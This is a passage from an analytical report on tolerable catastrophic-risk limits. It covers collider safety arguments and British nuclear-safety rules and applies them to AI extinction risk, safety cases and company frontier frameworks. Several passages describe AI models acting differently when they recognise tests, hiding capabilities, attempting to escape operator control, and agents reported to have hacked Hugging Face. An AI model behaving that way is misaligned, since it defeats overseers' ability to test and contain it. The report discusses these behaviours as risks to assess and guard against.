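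Jaffe and colleagues thought all four conditions unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. A model that deliberately favoured strangelet production gave one typical dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one in that time would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. That is far below even the extended Dutch line, but it depends on a theory of strange matter that nobody had been able to test. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also looked for evidence that relied less on theory.

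### What the Moon's survival proves

Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for about 5 billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei from space strike iron in its surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ such collisions had occurred at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Most strangelets made this way would be moving fast and would break up in the lunar soil, so the committee counted only one collision in a million, which left 10²².

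If each collision has a probability p of making a dangerous strangelet, about 10²² × p of them should have formed on the Moon. One would have been enough to convert the Moon to strange matter. Because the Moon still exists, the committee took the expected number to be less than 1, so p is below 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the chance of disaster in that period.

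The bound gets weaker as the lunar collisions are made to resemble RHIC's more closely. RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are heavier than iron and much rarer in cosmic rays, and it does so at higher energy. The last column multiplies each bound by the 6 billion people then alive, as Kent did:

| Lunar collisions that count | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
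| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 | 6 billion |

A bound of 1 rules nothing out. The committee gave the most weight to the first row because it expected strangelets to be more likely at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough to substitute for gold.

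In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that even these bounds are too favourable to the collider. If the Moon should have received one dangerous strangelet on average, it still had a 37 per cent chance of receiving none, so its survival is hardly surprising. Excluding a risk with 95 per cent confidence requires an expected number of about three dangerous strangelets, which makes each bound about three times weaker.

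The committee's revised report explicitly declines to decide what upper limit on the risk would be acceptable. According to Kent, the bounds in the first version were ten times weaker, and the physicists described one of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after he criticised them. Kent understood that the American government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to have it reauthorised.

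### What exploding stars prove

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) identified a gap in the argument that the Moon's survival shows RHIC is safe. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light, and collisions in the lunar soil would tear it apart. The Moon could therefore have survived for billions of years even if strangelets made at RHIC were dangerous.

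They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, nearly head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a star, which they would then destroy in something like a supernova. If p is the chance of making a slow strangelet in one collision, a star the size of the Sun has a chance of about 10¹⁶ × p of containing one. For a galaxy of 25 billion stars over 10 billion years, this gives

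stars destroyed per year ≈ (2.5 × 10¹⁰) × (10¹⁶ p) / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ p

Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding more than 2.5 to that number, so the expression above must be less than 0.0025, and p must be less than 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is then below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which gives the ten-year bound of 2 in 100 million mentioned earlier. If strangelets consumed stars very slowly, the bound would be a hundred times weaker.

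This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but decayed before a star could form, would leave no trace in the sky and could still start to grow at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived, but admitted that observation alone could not provide an entirely satisfactory bound. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such gaps and stressed that they do not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

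The bound was much weaker for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was then building. The LHC would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and suitable cosmic rays are rarer at that energy. Dar and colleagues calculated that the margin of safety fell by a factor of about 53,000. That puts the bound at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as HSE's limit on the risk to one member of the public. The team suggested improving the bound or relying more on theory.

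### Kent's limit

Kent accepted that the true risk was probably zero, but he judged an upper bound by asking whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. He thought the 120 expected deaths at the supernova bound were clearly too many. He argued that the expected toll is negligible only if it is well below one death, so the probability must be well below 1 in 6 billion. This limit applies to the whole experiment, however long it runs, and not to each year.

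His yearly limit comes from the National Radiological Protection Board, which advised on radiation in Britain. For a nuclear waste site, the Board capped the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed at 1 in 100,000 and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. It also set a separate cap of 1 in a million for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as representative:

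expected deaths allowed per year = 10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

limit for 6 billion deaths = 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

He concluded that an acceptable bound should be far below 10⁻¹⁵. In this report's terms, this is a limit line with a slope of 1 (no disaster aversion) and an anchor point of five deaths at 1 in a million a year.

Kent's arithmetic is right, but his starting point is questionable. The Board's figures limit the risk to an individual in a group of between a few and a few hundred people, and Kent converts them into a societal limit by choosing a typical death toll. If he had chosen 300 deaths instead of five, his limit would have been 60 times more lenient. If he had kept the Board's figure as an individual limit, the limit for extinction would have been 1 in a million a year. Radiation policy therefore leads to 10⁻¹⁵ only if N deaths are assumed to be at least N times as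 bad as one, a premise de Rujula would have to reject.

Kent then included future lives. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives. That is about 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. He conceded that it is hard to say who bears this loss.

### Benefits, progress and asteroids

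Critics told Kent he had ignored the experiment's benefits. He partly agreed, because a discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But this would be an argument that the risk was worth taking, whereas the physicists had called it negligible. He also thought the comparison with 120 certain deaths already took the benefits into account.

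Others objected that such strict limits would halt progress. Kent replied that nobody had shown this. At RHIC, he said, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds considerably. If a consistent policy proved impossible, people would have to reconsider it.

Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered versions of a numerical limit that Kent calls the asteroid test, one of them in a Brookhaven memo of February 2000. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Since humans might survive such an impact, the natural risk of extinction is perhaps 1 in a billion a year, so an artificial risk smaller than that might be acceptable. The supernova bound is twice this limit, and only the strongest of the lunar bounds is below it.

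Kent found the test unconvincing, although he knew thoughtful people who accepted it. He argued that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing to the far larger number of natural ones. The natural risk may also change, since people may learn to deflect asteroids. His objection also applies to HSE, which supported its own figure of 1 in a million partly by comparing it with the risk of death that people already face.

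### CERN's reviews

CERN commissioned two safety reviews of the LHC. The first, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found no danger. Only one of its six authors gave CERN as an affiliation. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors, four in CERN's theory division and one at an institute in Moscow.

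Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. The review did not convert these figures into upper bounds on risk. By the reasoning used for the Moon, the Earth's survival alone shows only that the risk from one LHC programme is below about 1 in 100,000, equivalent to about 80,000 expected deaths with today's population. The Sun's survival lowers the bound to 1 in a billion.

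The LHC safety review combined several arguments. For strangelets, it used results from RHIC, where particle production closely matched the furnace model and the density of nuclear matter fell as the energy rose. Both findings made strangelets less likely at the LHC than at earlier machines. CERN planned to test the model again on the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions.

The Brookhaven committee had dismissed the risk from black holes because gravity between colliding particles was far too weak, but theorists then suggested that extra dimensions of space might make it much stronger. *Study of potentially dangerous events* relied on Hawking radiation, which should make a tiny black hole evaporate almost at once. Ellis and colleagues also considered black holes that did not evaporate, since no experiment had directly detected that radiation. Cosmic rays would have made these too, and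 some would have stopped inside dense stars such as white dwarfs and destroyed them, yet astronomers can see very old white dwarfs. In the remaining cases, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the life of the solar system.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises the physicists for replacing one rationale with another as theory changed, but accepts that this doesn't show that the LHC is dangerous. The physicists were right to update their arguments, but anyone who had attached a tiny probability to the 1999 argument about black holes would have had to withdraw that figure within a few years.

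The 2008 review concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns". It gave no overall probability and no limit to compare one with, so its conclusion did not rely on Kent's figure or the asteroid test.

### Who decided, and how strict they were

At Los Alamos, a few scientists and officials made the decision in secret. They weighed the benefit of having the bomb before Germany, but Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test. For RHIC, the laboratory's director chose the reviewers and the American government authorised the collider. CERN's decision had the broadest political basis. A committee of outside scientists endorsed the 2008 review, according to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, and the review then went to the laboratory's governing council, which represented 20 European governments. Neither collider review weighed benefits against the risk, because the physicists maintained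 that there was no risk.

The table compares the figures with the limit of 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year obtained by extending R2P2's line to extinction at a slope of 1. It spreads the RHIC bounds evenly over ten years.

| Figure | What it is | Per year | Compared with R2P2's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | Reported limit for the bomb tests | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (one-off) | 2.4 million times higher |
| Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | Upper bound on the risk | 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 times higher |
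| Supernovae | Upper bound on the risk | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,600 times higher |
| Asteroid test | Limit that officials discussed | 10⁻⁹ | 800 times higher |
| Moon, iron at lower energy | Upper bound on the risk | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 times higher |
| Kent, people now alive | Proposed limit | 10⁻¹⁵ | About 1,000 times lower |
| Kent, with future lives | Proposed limit | 10⁻²² | About 10 billion times lower |

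Kent's strictest limit is still about six times more lenient than the extended Dutch line, which counts only people now alive. None of the strangelet bounds in the table meets even R2P2's line, although the strongest comes close. To show that RHIC met R2P2's line, the physicists had to rely on their theory of how strangelets form. They were well placed to do so because they had well-tested laws of physics and billions of years of natural collisions to check them against, both of which AI developers lack.

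## Could anyone show that an AI system meets such a limit?

Nobody has a method for showing that an AI system capable of killing everyone has less than a 1 in 800 billion chance of doing so in a year. Even 1 in a million looks too low to demonstrate. Tests can measure how often a model misbehaves under test conditions, but nobody can test for extinction itself, and anyone who calculates a tiny probability has to allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong. A developer has better prospects if it can show that its system is incapable of killing everyone.

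### Safety software in reactors

British regulators faced a smaller version of this problem when computers began to control reactor shutdowns. HSE wrote in 1992 that the lowest failure probability anyone could justifiably claim for safety software was about 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act, such as when a fault called for a shutdown.

Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and complexity makes these harder to find. A program usually has far too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification says, but the specification may leave out something that matters in the real plant. HSE therefore wanted safety software to be as simple as possible and separate from the software that ran the plant. It also insisted on a simpler, hardwired backup in modern British reactors, so that safety didn't depend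 on the computer alone.

Advanced AI models are far from this ideal. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its internal rules, so they lack a complete blueprint of its logic, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an electricity network. An engineer can list the generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these, and further training may change how it behaves.

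HSE's figure is more than 30 years old and applied to programs with a narrow, specified job. Software engineers have better tools now, but a developer who claimed a lower failure rate for a general-purpose model would still need very strong evidence.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If a value of p would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, we can reject that value with 95 per cent confidence. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest value we can't reject is

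p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kent's correction to the lunar bounds rests on the same reasoning.

| Failure probability to demonstrate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 1 in 800 billion (R2P2's line, slope 1) | 2.4 trillion |

If each trial is a year of operation, the trials in the last row would take more than 170 times the age of the universe. Aviation has a similar difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours to one in 114,155 aircraft-years. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to fly for about 340,000 aircraft-years without a catastrophic failure to show by testing alone that it meets this limit, so it has to rely mainly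 on analysing the design.

AI developers can run a model millions of times at little cost, which is an advantage, but it is harder to make the tests resemble real use. HSE accepted evidence from samples of inputs only if they were statistically representative of what the software would meet in operation. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, in which case even a million clean results reveal little about its behaviour in real use. OpenAI wants developers to track whether their models detect that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model might also hide what it can do, and Murray and colleagues warn that this would make all their risk models underestimate the danger at once.

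A developer can't run trials to measure how often an AI system causes human extinction. The historical record can't supply the rate either, because anyone alive to check it will find no human extinction. The developer can only test for earlier steps, such as a model trying to escape from its operator's control. If the developer ran 30,000 realistic tests and saw no attempt, it could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 per use. At a million uses a day, that would still allow up to 100 attempts a day, and the developer would have to estimate how often an attempt leads to disaster.

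### Combining several safeguards

Engineers calculate very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. In HSE's example, the main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail about once every 100 years, and the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 demands. The chance that both fail is therefore about 1 in 10 million a year.

By the same method, three safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 demands would all fail together once in a trillion demands. An AI system that needed them once a year would just meet R2P2's extended line. But the calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If something with a 1 in a million chance of happening each year would defeat all three, the total risk is about 1 in a million a year, or 800,000 times the limit.

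HSE's assessors looked for such common causes. If two emergency pumps used the same electricity supply, the assessors might ask for one to run on steam instead. HSE was most worried about human actions that disable several protections at once. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the signals and deliberately suspended the emergency cooling system.

A capable AI system could itself be the common cause of several safeguards failing, because it might look for a weakness in each. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company then concluded it should not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone, and now also monitors its most capable models in most settings. During training it cuts off live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.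 This is a good way to find gaps, but when the models find none, OpenAI learns only that those models failed on those attempts, and the next model may be more capable.

HSE treated its own results as rough comparisons. It said that a calculated failure chance of 1 in a million meant roughly that the risk was a hundred times smaller than everyday risks such as a fatal road accident. Nobody could be certain that the assessors had considered everything.

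### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula, using the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report normally gives only P(X|A). The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong.

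Suppose a developer calculates a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a trillion, but we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction that year. The calculated risk adds about 10⁻¹² and the possible flaw adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, so the total is about 1 in a million. Even if the developer reduced the calculated risk to zero, the total would hardly change.

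One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is an optimistic estimate for a new and complicated argument. The physicists who first relied on the Moon's survival were careful experts, but other physicists soon found a gap in their reasoning.

A flawed argument doesn't mean the danger is real, though. Strangelets would probably be harmless or non-existent even if every published proof of safety had a hole in it, so P(X|not A) for a collider could be extremely small. For AI, people disagree about this probability. A developer could also offer two arguments. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million, and the second term falls to 1 in a billion. That is still 800 times the limit on R2P2's extended line, and two arguments about the same model are likely to share assumptions.

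### What experts estimate

The spread of opinion was already wide in the XPT, the forecasting tournament of late 2022. Its participants spent months trying to persuade each other. They included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events. The third column spreads each estimate evenly over the 78 years to 2100:

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Probability | Yearly equivalent |
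|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 1 in 600 |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 1 in 31,000 |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 1 in 7,800 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |

The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers close to zero. The figures are old for such a fast-changing field, and they cover all AI rather than one system.

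HSE's limit for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, falls in the middle of the table. The median AI expert's estimate was above it and the median superforecaster's was below. This disagreement hardly matters for the extended societal lines, because even the lowest figure in the table is about 26 million times R2P2's slope-1 limit. A forecast would meet that limit only if it put the total risk by 2100 below about 1 in 10 billion.

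The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not use these probabilities at all. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction from AI. Another is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones give an estimate for impacts nobody has seen. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will control it.

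That leaves personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record doesn't help with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better on a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion on another common rule. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks by a factor of 10,000 for a whole career without anyone noticing.

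They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. British safety law instead makes the company show that it has done enough. HSE's reason was that people do not bear industrial risks voluntarily. Someone who accepts that reason could agree with every criticism of the forecasts and still conclude that developers haven't proved their systems safe.

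### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to allow the system or forbid it. Suppose the expected benefits are worth £1 trillion a year. At £2 million per death, the loss of all 8 billion people would be valued at £16,000 trillion. On those values, approving the system makes sense only if the yearly risk of extinction is below 1 in 16,000. A government that approves it therefore acts as if the risk is below that level, and one that bans it acts as if the risk is higher, even if neither states a number.

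Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is another made-up number, and that officials should choose policies that help across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but one reader of their essay replied that a policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and think these would probably increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities. Anyone who sets policy without estimating the risk still chooses how much of it to tolerate, and makes that choice harder for others to examine.

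### How far risk models get

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, try to replace a single guess with many smaller ones by breaking a route to harm into steps and estimating each. For cyberattacks, they estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, each stage's chance of success, and the damage. If 100 groups each made ten attempts a year, and one in 50 succeeded and cost the victim $5 million, the yearly damage would be $100 million. If AI raised the success rate to one in 20, the damage would rise to $250 million.

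The real models use ranges instead of single figures. A computer draws values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The result might be a statement such as "a 10 per cent chance of more than a given sum in damage", which a regulator can compare with a limit. In the companion cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each step.

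People can check this method against real losses, which is an important advantage over a survey. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and real losses don't change, the model is wrong somewhere. Researchers would not get this feedback on an extinction model. Murray and colleagues think their approach could cover loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, mostly of familiar kinds and over about the next 12 months.

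They also acknowledge that their ranges probably underestimate the total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, because the ranges express uncertainty about the average outcome. They recommend modelling those events separately. They acknowledge too that they had to describe each scenario in so much detail that they could not cover every route to harm. They therefore have no figure for total risk, which is what the British and Dutch rules limit.

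Wisakanto and colleagues cover more kinds of harm, but less precisely. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear engineers use, and sort many possible harms by likelihood and severity into wide bands, each spanning a factor of ten, for example. According to Touzet and colleagues, Wisakanto's group suggests multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

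Multiplying invented values of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in a million. If each value could be ten times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. The top of that range is ten times HSE's individual limit for the public, and the bottom is far below it. Ranges like this express the uncertainty more honestly than a single figure and can help a developer decide which danger to tackle first, but they are too wide to show compliance with a strict limit.

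### How far safety cases get

The AI company Anthropic sketched safety cases in 2024 and wrote that such an argument should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. Buhl, Sett and colleagues supported the approach in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) but warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

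If the argument that an AI system meets such a limit depends on 20 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82 per cent. To keep the chance of any being false below 1 in a million, the chance of each being false would have to be below about 1 in 20 million. No existing test of an AI model's motives can provide close to that level of confidence.

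Touzet and colleagues object to using safety cases in place of risk models. The writer of a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a claim that the system is safe, and doesn't have to trace every way it could fail. Writers also replace claims they can't test with similar ones they can. "The model will not help a terrorist" might become "the model failed these 50 laboratory questions". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook contrary evidence, and that they should instead try to prove it unsafe. Touzet and colleagues would include risk models in the safety case as evidence.

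They also found that all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove, because today's models are too opaque for such guarantees. Even if Anthropic is right that a full proof is infeasible, developers may still be able to prove safety properties of a simpler component, such as the mechanism that cuts off a model's network access.

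In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than most earlier company statements by saying that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This requirement would catch dangers that arise before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines don't cover deployment. They include tamper-proof records of what agents do and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

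By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. These measures probably reduce the risk, and a regulator applying ALARP would want them. But a list of good controls can't show that the remaining risk is below a numerical limit, because it gives no estimate of how often they will all fail.

### When nobody knows the likelihood

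When HSE does not know how likely an event is, it concentrates on the consequences and, at the extreme, assumes that the event will happen. An appendix to R2P2 shows this approach on a diagram whose axes are uncertainty about the likelihood and uncertainty about the consequences. When HSE knows the likelihood and consequences well, it uses ordinary risk assessment. As the consequences become less certain, it works with plausible scenarios.

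Extinction from AI is unusual because its likelihood is extremely uncertain but its death toll is not. If a regulator responds to that uncertainty by assuming that extinction will happen, the result is a near-prohibition. No safeguard could lift it by making extinction less likely, because the regulator would still assume that extinction will happen.

To apply this rule, a regulator would first need a test of whether a route to extinction is credible for the system in question. If every imaginable route counted, it would have to ban even ordinary software such as spreadsheets. HSE's requirement that a risk be reasonably foreseeable is a start, but people who disagree about AI would also disagree about which risks are reasonably foreseeable.

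The procedure is more useful if the regulator applies it to an earlier event, assuming that the model will try to escape or that a criminal will steal it, and then asking what would happen. OpenAI already does something like this during training. It says that it relies on containment because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. If a model could do only limited damage outside its sandbox, the regulator can judge that damage without estimating how likely an escape is.

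Some safety cases already use this approach, arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. Touzet and colleagues cite a template for cyberattacks. A developer that made the argument successfully for extinction would have reduced the possible death toll instead of the frequency, as Hong Kong did when it moved its explosives away from the city. The argument could still be flawed, because testers may miss an ability or somebody may add one later by giving the model new tools. Once a model is capable of killing everyone, the argument no longer applies and the developer has to rely on its controls. If nobody can be confident that those controls would work, HSE's framework allows a regulator to refuse the system without calculating a probability.

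## What limits do AI developers, regulators and researchers use or propose?

The research organisation SaferAI evaluated the safety policies of twelve AI companies in 2025. None of the companies had stated what probability of catastrophe it would tolerate. Most companies instead set limits on what a model can do. Researchers have proposed clearer limits, but often without specifying a probability. Other industries publish tolerable probabilities, but most of these are far too lenient for extinction unless adjusted for the death toll.

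### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards or stopping. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm, like every limit line in the earlier sections. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many percentage points the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage may rise.

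They prefer risk thresholds in principle because these concern the harm itself, while the same ability may be harmless in a model that a hospital runs for its own staff and dangerous in one that anybody can download. But nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, so they recommend that a company choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to choose the risk threshold, and that it could play a more direct part in decisions if the estimates improve.

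Some invented numbers show how the conversion works. Suppose that a regulator tolerates a 1 in a million chance each year that terrorists use a model to cause extinction through a pandemic. Ten groups a year try to make a suitable pathogen, and 1 in 10,000 successful attempts would kill everyone. If s is each group's chance of success with the model's help, then

10 × s × (1/10,000) ≤ 1/1,000,000

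so s can be at most 1 in 1,000. The developer now has a limit on ability that it might be able to test, since by the rule of three about 3,000 realistic trials without a success would support it. With R2P2's extended limit of 1 in 800 billion, however, s can be at most 1 in 800 million, and the developer would need 2.4 billion trials. The compromise makes a moderate limit easier to apply, but it doesn't help with a very strict one. The other two numbers in the formula are also guesses, and the capability threshold inherits their errors.

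Koessler and colleagues discuss ALARP and F-N diagrams as tools that other industries use, but they draw no F-N line for AI. They advise making a threshold stricter if it covers fewer kinds of harm or a shorter period. For example, a limit that covers only pandemics should be stricter than one that covers all harms, because a model might also cause deaths in other ways.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally wanted several groups to help set thresholds, and different types of threshold for different purposes. They were divided on how to set each type, how many there should be, and what role compute thresholds should play, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

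### What companies and governments promised

The pledge that companies made at Seoul in 2024 let them choose the kind of threshold, but it said that someone should be able to assess whether a model had crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union announced at the same summit that they too intended to define thresholds, before the next summit in France. Both pledges called for contributions from a range of trusted outsiders.

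European law has since given the companies' own policies some legal weight. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework. Under the code's second draft, from December 2024, developers were to state the conditions under which they would stop because their safeguards could not keep the risk below "an unacceptable level". The quoted passage gives no figure for that level.

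California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine is small compared with what ALARP could require a developer to spend. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague limits, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop at a 1 in 10,000 risk than a promise to avoid "severe" risk.

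### Severity without a probability

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul pledge, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent for exemplary treatment, and the researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

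One group of criteria asked whether the company had set a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 22 per cent on this, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others were below 10. Several companies described the harm they wanted to prevent, some of them in numbers:

| Company | Harm described in its framework | Probability it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not stated |
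| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", undefined | Not stated |

xAI's figure gives a number of deaths but no probability, so it fixes only a position on the horizontal axis of an F-N graph. At 100 deaths, R2P2's line with a slope of 1 would set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the Dutch line would set it at 1 in 10 million. xAI seems to have expected to tolerate some risk of such an attack rather than none, because it promised only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

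These descriptions also set no upper bound on the harm. An attack that kills 101 people and one that kills 8 billion both exceed xAI's figure, and the framework does not indicate that the second should be rarer. None of the twelve frameworks therefore contained a numerical limit for extinction. They were least specific about a system that escapes human control. xAI set no tolerance for that, and Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to them. Cohere left out autonomous AI because it considered research on the likelihood of such harm immature. HSE would draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because it gives more weight to consequences when their likelihood is uncertain.

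Some frameworks mentioned likelihood. NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability, and Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high. Meta planned to reduce risks to "moderate" levels but didn't explain what moderate meant. A company can use words like these to rank its own risks, but outsiders can't compare them with a limit. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is low for most business decisions, yet it would be at HSE's individual limit for the public.

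The evaluation has several limits. Stelling and colleagues could assess only what companies promised, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They gave companies credit for having a threshold, even a far too lenient one. They describe their criteria as aspirational. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, and Anthropic released a new version in February 2026. Still, the finding about probabilities doesn't depend on fine judgements of quality, because it requires checking only whether a framework states an acceptable probability.

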